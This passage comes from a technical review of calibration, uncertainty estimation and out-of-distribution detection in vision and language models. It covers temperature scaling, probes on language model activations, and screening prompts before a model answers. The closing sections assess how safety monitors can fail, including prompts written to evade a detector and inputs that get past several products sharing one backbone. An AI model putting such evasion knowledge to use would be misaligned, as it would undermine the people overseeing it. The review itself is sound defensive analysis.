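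They object that tuning requires a lot of computation and additional data. The computation is minor, since tuning only searches over one number (Song and colleagues try 300 values). The need for data matters more, because the held-out images need labels and can't also be used to train the network.

Holding out 10% of the CIFAR-100 training set leaves 5,000 images for tuning the temperature. If the classifier is 80% accurate, its measured accuracy on those images has a standard error of about 0.6 points. If the dataset has only 500 labelled images, 10% is 50, and the standard error rises to 5.7 points. The tuned confidence could then easily be off by more than the calibration error of the pretrained networks in the table.

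Cross-validation would reduce this problem. A developer could train five networks, each leaving out a different fifth of the images, and fit one temperature to all 500 held-out predictions. That lowers the standard error to about 1.8 points but takes five training runs. The temperature would also come from networks trained on 400 images, which may be more overconfident than the final network.

Measuring calibration also requires labelled data, and a small test set gives a noisy estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier is 80% confident about every image, and a developer tests it on 500 images split evenly into 15 bins. Chance alone would produce a measured calibration error of about 5.5% on average. A difference of one or two points between two classifiers trained on small datasets is therefore weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

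### A fairer comparison

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* comes closest to the comparison missing in 2019. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks, on images including wildlife photographs, chest X-rays and tissue samples. They trained some from random weights, using six architectures, and fine-tuned others from large pretrained networks such as DINOv2 and CLIP. They then applied the same correction methods, including temperature scaling, to both groups.

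The fine-tuned networks were better calibrated on both familiar and shifted data whichever correction the researchers used, so the difference remained after temperature scaling, at least on these tasks. Shifted data show the familiar classes under new conditions, such as X-rays from another hospital's scanner. A separate test of model size indicated that the improvement came from pretraining rather than from the larger networks.

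In one comparison, Roschewitz and colleagues tested the fine-tuned networks against from-scratch networks corrected with a method that also uses pictures of textures. This comparison is less even than it looks, because the method improves calibration on shifted data but often worsens it on familiar data. However, the fine-tuned networks were also much better calibrated when the researchers combined several networks and used ordinary temperature scaling for both groups.

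An older study found no such benefit on ImageNet. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models, partly to check Guo and colleagues' finding that larger and more accurate networks were worse calibrated. Vision transformers and MLP-Mixer were both accurate and well calibrated, even after all the models were temperature-scaled.

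The amount of pretraining data did not explain this. The table shows the calibration error (%) of two BiT ResNets on ImageNet-1k after temperature scaling.

| Pretraining data | Images | Smaller ResNet-50 | Larger ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 1.3 million | 1.85 | 2.72 |
| ImageNet-21k | 12.8 million | 1.82 | 3.11 |
| JFT-300M | 300 million | 1.85 | 2.36 |

The networks in the first row learned only from the target dataset, so this in effect compares pretraining with training from scratch. Pretraining on over 200 times as many images made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on their calibration. Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture matters more.

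These small differences are hard to interpret because the study used 100 bins with about 400 test images in each. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier that was always 80% confident would show an error of about 1.6%. This sampling noise is smaller in bins where accuracy is close to 0% or 100%, but it probably still accounts for much of the 1.85%. Minderer and colleagues also found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration.

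The size of the labelled dataset may explain why the two studies disagree. ImageNet-1k has over a million labelled images, enough to train a ResNet well and fit its temperature precisely. The eight tasks in the 2025 study have fewer, so pretraining could help more there. That would be consistent with the evidence on detection with few labels, but neither study varied the number of labels while keeping everything else fixed.

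### Recent vision models and shifted data

Some newer pretrained networks are instead underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent networks with three older ones on ImageNet. ConvNeXt, one of the recent ones, classified 86.2% of the pictures correctly but had a calibration error of 9.4%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a calibration error of only 3.8%. Temperature scaling reduced both errors and left ConvNeXt with the lower one, at 1.6% compared with 2.1% for the vision transformer.

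Pretraining may not be the cause of the underconfidence. The older transformer was also trained on ImageNet-21k, and the recent networks differ in architecture and training recipe too. Hekler and colleagues did not try to separate these possible causes.

Underconfidence can be an advantage on shifted data. On ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set with the same classes, the recent networks' calibration error fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points, while the older networks' rose by 1.6 to 5.1 points. For example, suppose a network is 86% accurate and 77% confident, and a shift lowers its accuracy to 70% and its confidence to 71%. The gap shrinks from nine points to one. If temperature scaling had first raised its confidence to 86%, and the shift then lowered that to 80%, the gap would be ten points.

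Temperature scaling raised the calibration error of EVA, one of the recent networks, by 1.8 points on ImageNet pictures at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 points at the highest. The recent networks were still better calibrated than the older ones after temperature scaling, even under severe shifts.

This advantage may depend on how closely the pretraining data resemble the target data. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four ImageNet networks on medical images and found that ConvNeXt and ResNet were better calibrated than the two transformers, which was not the case on ImageNet. When they corrupted pictures of skin lesions, calibration got worse as accuracy fell for all four networks, including the recent ones. They did not train any of the networks from scratch on these images, so the results don't show whether pretraining still helped.

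Calibration failed more clearly on satellite images. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested frozen networks pretrained either on satellite data or on general images, then added synthetic clouds to the test pictures. Under fairly heavy cloud, the average calibration error was 40.0% for the satellite networks and 24.1% for the general ones. Temperatures fitted on clear pictures improved calibration on clear pictures, but under cloud they slightly raised the errors, to 40.3% and 25.1%. Specialised pretraining therefore doesn't guarantee reliable confidence, and a temperature fitted in one set of conditions may not suit another.

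### Calibration after further training

A pretrained network's calibration also depends on how it is fine-tuned. *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?* (2025) studied CLIP classifiers trained across several separate datasets. LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed, gave low calibration errors on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 over a wide range of temperatures. Methods that changed only the text prompts were more sensitive to the temperature.

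LoRA models are not always better calibrated than fully fine-tuned ones. In one run with the language model RoBERTa, *Annotation Entropy Predicts Per-Example Learning Dynamics in LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a calibration error of 1.8% after full fine-tuning and about 15% after LoRA. Average confidence was 96% for the fully fine-tuned model and 76% to 80% for the LoRA versions, so the LoRA versions were probably underconfident. *HypeLoRA* (2026) found that the better method depended on the language task.

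In large language models, calibration can change greatly after pretraining. A base model has only learned to predict text, while instruction tuning trains it to follow requests. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compares both versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. The table shows results for the base model, then for the instruction-tuned one in its usual chat format.

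| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion weights | 62.8 → 69.1 | 6.6 → 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 74.0 → 79.3 | 5.7 → 10.9 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 67.7 → 73.0 | 4.3 → 24.2 |
| Qwen3, 30 billion | 81.4 → 83.2 | 4.0 → 13.7 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 49.5 → 58.1 | 6.2 → 42.1 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 73.0 → 74.5 | 10.3 → 24.5 |

Every model became more accurate but worse calibrated. Calibration error rose by 15.8 points on average. Instruction tuning itself accounted for 13.1 of those points, and the chat format accounted for the rest.

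Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, offer an explanation for the good calibration of base models. Suppose a model is 70% confident on a group of yes-or-no questions but gets only 60% right. Its average loss is then

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696,$$

and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the loss to 0.673. Pretraining minimises this loss, so it should remove such errors wherever the model can easily learn the correction. Reinforcement learning, a common part of instruction tuning, rewards preferred answers instead and gives no such guarantee. In their experiments, base models were usually well calibrated about the meaning of their answers, but models tuned with reinforcement learning were not. Base models also lost this calibration when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

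Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not fit a temperature to either version of their models, and doing so might remove much of the difference between the two versions. They found a simpler way to reduce the tuned models' overconfidence without retraining, which was to put a model's answer in the user's message when asking about it. The tuned models were more confident in the same answer when it appeared as their own.

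## Whether uncertainty signals carry over to new tasks

Many developers download a pretrained backbone instead of training their own. Downloading a warning signal with it would let a classifier for a new task flag doubtful inputs from the first day. This section is about how much of a detector developers can reuse in this way.

The features carry over well, as the results for frozen backbones show. A scoring rule such as Mahalanobis distance is a formula that applies to any task, but the developer has to compute the means and covariance from the new task's data. A trained uncertainty estimator, a small network that outputs an uncertainty for each input, may or may not work on data from outside its training set. The threshold for turning scores into decisions generally does not carry over.

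### Why each task needs its own threshold

Suppose a developer fits the label-free Mahalanobis distance to 50,000 familiar images, using the 384 features of the small DINOv3 model. If the features are normally distributed and the added regularisation term is negligible, the average squared distance of a new familiar image is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D^2\big] = d\,\frac{N+1}{N-d-2}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $N$ the number of training images. Here the average is 387, and a threshold of about 433 accepts 95% of familiar images. On another task with only 1,000 training images, the average is 626, so the old threshold would reject nearly every familiar image. The new images need not be any stranger than the old ones. The smaller dataset just gives a worse estimate of the covariance.

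A developer can reset the threshold using only familiar inputs, by scoring some held-out ones and picking the value that 95% of them pass. The resulting false-alarm rate has a standard error of about one percentage point with 500 held-out inputs and about three with 50.

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues (2023) point out in *URL* that nobody can calibrate an uncertainty estimate before knowing the task, because even the number of classes is unknown. A random guess is right half the time with two classes but only 1% of the time with 100. They therefore test only whether a transferred estimator ranks inputs correctly, and leave calibration until data from the new task is available.

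### Uncertainty estimators for images

Kirchhof, Mucsányi and colleagues trained eleven uncertainty estimators on ImageNet-1k and applied them, without further training, to photographs of birds, cars and products sold online. They had no classifier for these datasets, so they counted a picture as correct if its nearest neighbour in feature space showed the same category. The AUROC is the probability that an incorrect picture receives a higher uncertainty than a correct one.

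The best uncertainty estimator averaged 56.9%, compared with 68% for a network trained on the target classes. The features transferred better, with the best pretrained ResNet-50 finding a neighbour of the right category for 48% of pictures, compared with 54% after training on the target data.

Most estimators exceeded 70% on ImageNet, but their performance there barely predicted their performance elsewhere (a rank correlation of 0.09). A simpler check, how often an estimator gave a cropped picture a higher uncertainty than the original, predicted transfer better (a correlation of 0.54). An ordinary classifier fine-tuned on only about two labelled pictures per class ranked its errors as well as the best transferred estimators did.

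A year later, Kirchhof, Collier and colleagues (2024), in *Pretrained Visual Uncertainties*, trained an estimator on the much larger ImageNet-21k. They froze a vision transformer and added a small network that outputs an uncertainty $u$. For each pair of pictures, this network learns which one gives the classifier the higher loss. If that is picture 1, the training loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; m - (u_1 - u_2)\big), \qquad m = 0.1$$

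so the loss is zero only once picture 1's uncertainty is at least 0.1 higher. (The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, but the text describes this version.) The table gives the AUROC (%) on the pretraining data and on some of the twelve other datasets.

| Dataset | AUROC |
|---|---|
| ImageNet-21k | 79.1 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 75.8 |
| Oxford Pets | 74.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.6 |
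| Textures | 64.9 |
| Birds | 62.6 |
| Online products | 60.7 |
| Cars | 58.9 |
| House numbers | 49.5 |

The estimator was better than chance on eleven of the twelve datasets and failed on house numbers. On birds, products and cars it averaged 60.7%, which is better than the 2023 result but well short of 68%. It did best on datasets that resemble ImageNet-21k, which probably includes many of their categories, so a new dataset may not contain new kinds of object. The entropy of the original ImageNet-21k classifier gave results similar to the estimator's on every dataset. The trained estimator's main advantage is that it is much smaller than a final layer with about 21,000 outputs.

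However, this estimator can't detect OOD inputs. When Kirchhof and colleagues used it to separate pretraining images from images in the new datasets, the AUROC was 50.3%. It responds to causes of ambiguity, such as blur, tight cropping or an odd camera angle, and it separated images that human annotators found ambiguous from clear ones with an AUROC of 70.1%. The researchers consider ignoring unfamiliarity an advantage, because every image in a new dataset may be unfamiliar, and a signal for that would hide the differences between clear and ambiguous images. In a search for matching pet photographs, rejecting the most uncertain 10% of queries reduced the error rate from 22.8% to 19.6%.

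The 2023 benchmark also shows a difference between detecting a new dataset and ranking errors within it. The length of the feature vector, which one of the training methods ignores, separated ImageNet from the new datasets with an AUROC of 73%. Estimators that predict the classifier's loss were weaker at separating the datasets, though they were among the best at ranking errors within a new one. A developer therefore has to decide whether the system needs a signal of unfamiliar data, a signal of likely errors, or both.

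### Probes on language models

Language models often make false statements fluently, and researchers have tried to detect these statements from the models' internal activations. A probe, usually a linear classifier, is trained on activations from answers marked right or wrong, and then predicts whether a new answer is right. Whether a signal learned on one dataset works on another is also a question for probes, although they don't directly measure ambiguity or unfamiliarity.

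*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares 19 kinds of input to a probe on seven datasets of short questions, yes-or-no questions and multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROC (%). The figures for the training dataset are averages over five language models, and the others are for Qwen3-8B alone, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same question type | New question type |
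|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 82.8 | 79.7 | 64.0 |
| Last activation | 81.9 | 79.2 | 60.3 |
| Attention to the prompt | 82.4 | 82.1 | 54.7 |
| Ten highest word probabilities | 75.3 | 63.9 | 58.8 |
| Internal variance | 75.6 | 76.0 | 74.6 |

The probes that did best on their own dataset still worked on new datasets with the same type of question but lost most of their advantage over chance when the question type changed. Internal variance started lower and hardly fell. It combines the entropy of the model's output with two measures of how much the activations differ between layers. One of these is

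$$1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

where $\bar h_l$ is the average activation vector in layer $l$, and layer 0 is the model's input layer. The value is 0 if the vector points the same way in every layer and approaches 1 if the directions are scattered. A probe that receives only a few such numbers has less opportunity to memorise the peculiarities of one dataset than a probe that receives thousands of activations.

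Internal variance may be less dependable than its row in the table suggests. When Srey and colleagues trained probes on only one of the two layer measures, probes trained on different datasets sometimes ranked the same answers in nearly opposite orders. The ranking of the inputs also changed substantially on another model, Gemma 3.

Probes carried over less well on longer answers. Srey and colleagues trained a probe on 256 factual claims from short biographies written by Qwen3-8B. It reached 78.2% on similar biographies but averaged 62.0% on eight other sets of texts, about subjects such as films and cities. The entropy of the model's output, which needs no training, averaged 68.2% on those eight sets. Probes trained on the short-question datasets were among the best methods for Qwen3-8B, but for Gemma and Llama, methods that need no training were often as good or better.

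Other studies found uneven transfer. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators* (2025), probes on Llama 2 and Mistral did much worse on new datasets, which suggests that they overfitted to the training data. *Grounding Probes* (2026) reports AUROCs of 84% to 94% for question answering in a new dataset but only 64% to 70% for summaries, although the training data included summaries. In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), a probe trained on biomedical questions had the best result on its own dataset (96.9%) and the worst on the two others (62.6% and 64.6%). As with the image estimators, performance on the training task was a poor guide to how well a probe transferred.

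Some probes have carried over better to new datasets. *TriLens* (2026) tested a probe that uses the entropy of the predictions at each layer. It averaged 84.8% over twelve transfers between datasets, compared with 90.7% on the datasets it was trained on, while an older probe on raw activations fell from 77.8% to 67.8%. *DUD* (2026) describes a probe whose performance on new question-answering datasets was competitive with training on them. Both papers used datasets of fairly similar questions, so their results are compatible with the sharp drop that Srey and colleagues found between question types.

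A probe also depends on the model whose activations it reads. *CHORD* (2026) applied three kinds of probe trained on one language model to the activations of another, using three models with about 8 billion weights each. Performance dropped almost to chance, even though the activation vectors had the same length. But a probe can still work when a different model wrote the answer. Srey and colleagues passed finished answers through a second model, used a probe trained for that model, and often got comparable results. This could make probes usable with commercial models whose activations are not public.

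For many of the inputs that Srey and colleagues tested, probes trained on 128 to 256 labelled answers gave satisfactory results on the same dataset. A developer who can label that many answers from the new task has little reason to transfer a probe from another task instead of retraining it.

### Screening prompts before the model answers

A detector can also check a request before the model responds. Barkley and colleagues demonstrated this with Qwen3-4B, the largest of their Qwen3 models. Before writing its first word, a language model computes activations for every word or word fragment in the prompt. Barkley and colleagues averaged these into one vector of 2,560 numbers and scored it with ReSCOPED, their small diffusion-based detector. If the score is too unusual, the system can refuse the request or send it elsewhere.

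The language model has to compute the activations anyway, so the detector adds only about 5.4 milliseconds on one Nvidia 4090, a consumer graphics card. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs no labels, detects unfamiliar requests about as well and needs even less computing.

The demonstration used only CLINC150, on which the detector's AUROC is 90.0%. Barkley and colleagues set the threshold at the 99th percentile of familiar scores, which should produce about 1% false alarms, but they do not report what share of unfamiliar requests it catches. In their example requests, which were scored word by word, scores were unstable after the first few words because the average then covers very little text and the detector was trained on complete requests. A system that checked after every word would have many chances to raise a false alarm, so it would need a stricter threshold than one that checks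 once.

CLINC150 consists of short requests to an assistant with a fixed list of functions, so "unfamiliar" has a clear meaning. The meaning is much less clear for a general chatbot that people use for poetry, tax questions and programming. The test also doesn't measure how the detector would handle long documents, conversations with many turns, or prompts written to evade it. A detector that looks for unfamiliar requests may also flag harmless ones that are easy to answer and miss dangerous ones that look ordinary.

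### Do common detectors answer the wrong question?

Li and colleagues (2025) argue that distance scores measure whether an input's features are unusual, while scores such as MSP measure whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose. In their view, these common detectors therefore don't measure whether the input comes from a different distribution.

A classifier can be uncertain about the label of a familiar image and confident about the label of an OOD one. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several of the listed classes, so a classifier is rightly unsure which one to name. Uncertainty scores separated these photographs from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 60%. ImageNet classifiers were so confident about images of striped textures that the scores performed close to chance. Across 14 models, scores based on logits or probabilities had an average FPR95 above 60%.

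One of their language examples is less convincing. A classifier trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another accepted over 95% of the sentence pairs from the SNLI dataset, which were treated as OOD. But SNLI uses the same three categories as the training data. If OOD means a new category, these pairs are not OOD, even though they come from a new source, and the classifier should accept them.

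Modelling the familiar data better does not solve the problem either. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{P(\text{OOD} \mid x)}{P(\text{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \text{OOD})}{p(x \mid \text{ID})} \cdot \frac{P(\text{OOD})}{P(\text{ID})}$$

and a model of familiar data supplies only $p(x \mid \text{ID})$. Li and colleagues give an example with one feature, which is normally distributed with variance 1 around 0 for familiar inputs and around 2 for unfamiliar ones. A detector that knows the familiar distribution perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side, which works out to an AUROC of 85.5%. A detector that wrongly places the familiar mean far below 0 flags only high values, and its AUROC approaches 92.1%. The worse model detects better because its error happens to point away from the outliers.

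Common remedies have drawbacks. Adding an "anything else" category works when the training outliers resemble the later ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "anything else". It recognised bottles and cans as unfamiliar but not hamsters and mice. Outlier exposure improved detection on most of their tests, but it lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on altered images of familiar categories by more than 10%. Bayesian methods measure uncertainty about the network's weights, which shrinks as familiar data accumulates, even though unfamiliar objects still exist. This is less of a problem for small datasets, where Bayesian averaging helped Raina and Schmah's digit classifiers.

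Unusual features are an imperfect proxy for unfamiliar objects, but they may still be useful because the two often occur together. Li and colleagues accept that pretraining on many classes generally improves detection. Barkley and colleagues' results weaken part of the argument against current detectors, because broad pretraining can supply distinctions that a narrow classifier never learns. But their detectors still measure only whether features are unusual, and Li and colleagues found that irrelevant features were a problem even for the largest DINOv2 model.

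It is also unclear what uncertainty methods should estimate in practice. Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The formula requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, which developers usually don't know. For many uses, the developer mainly wants to know whether the model's answer is likely to be wrong, so it is reasonable to flag an ambiguous photograph of two familiar objects.

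The argument therefore sets a limit on detectors but does not show that current ones are useless. A detector that does well on the kinds of outlier in a benchmark may fail completely on another kind.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a system receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are unfamiliar, and its detector has an FPR95 of 30%. It catches 70 of the unfamiliar inputs, but its threshold also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495. Only 70 of the 565 alarms, about 12%, are correct.

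In general, if a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the detector catches a share $r$ of those and rejects a share $a$ of the familiar ones, the share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,a}$$

A much better detector, with an FPR95 of 5%, would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar inputs, but the share of correct alarms would rise only to 16%, because the threshold still rejects 495 familiar inputs. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but miss more unfamiliar inputs. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, as in the prompt-screening demonstration, there would be 99 false alarms. If the detector then caught only 40 unfamiliar inputs, 29% of alarms would be correct.

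Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. It may be fine if a person spends a few seconds checking each flagged picture, but not if each alarm means stopping a production line or turning away a customer. If 1,000 of the 10,000 inputs were unfamiliar, 61% of the original detector's alarms would be correct, so a developer needs at least a rough idea of how common unfamiliar inputs are.

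### Consequences for safety

Systems that use the same frozen backbone may miss the same unfamiliar inputs. If two detectors each miss 30% of unfamiliar inputs and their errors are independent, only 9% of those inputs get past both, but if they miss the same inputs, the second detector adds nothing. Li and colleagues found that adding a distance score to MSP did not consistently beat either score alone, which suggests that two scores from one network often fail together. None of these studies measured whether a shared backbone causes separate products to fail on the same inputs, so that is an inference. If it is true, someone who finds an input that evades one product's detector could try it on the others.

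Fine-tuning can make a distance detector out of date, because the detector describes the features as they were when the developer fitted it. Suppose a backbone has 1,024 normally distributed features, and further training shifts each one by 0.3 standard deviations. With the old mean, covariance and threshold, the false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 64%. There is good evidence that fine-tuning changes the features and that details such as the learning rate affect detection. *CHORD* shows that probes fail when the model is replaced altogether, but it does not test a fine-tuned version of the same model. The need to refit is therefore well supported, but it is unknown how much worse a detector would perform without refitting after a typical update.

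Training a small monitor from scratch gives a team control over the training data but only weak guarantees about detection. Tajwar and colleagues found direct evidence of this weakness for photographs when they cut the CIFAR-100 training set to a tenth of its size. Such a monitor is also hard to test with little data. If it catches all of 50 test outliers, its true miss rate could still be almost 6% at 95% confidence, and that bound applies only to outliers of the same kind. A pretrained monitor tested on the same 50 outliers would have the same uncertainty.

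People who distrust broad features would conclude that a safety team should list the hazards it most needs to catch and test the monitor on each one. Reiss and colleagues' experiments support this for attributes such as facial expression, where guidance from the right labels improved detection. Extending the advice to monitors in general is an inference. A list also cannot cover hazards that nobody has thought of.
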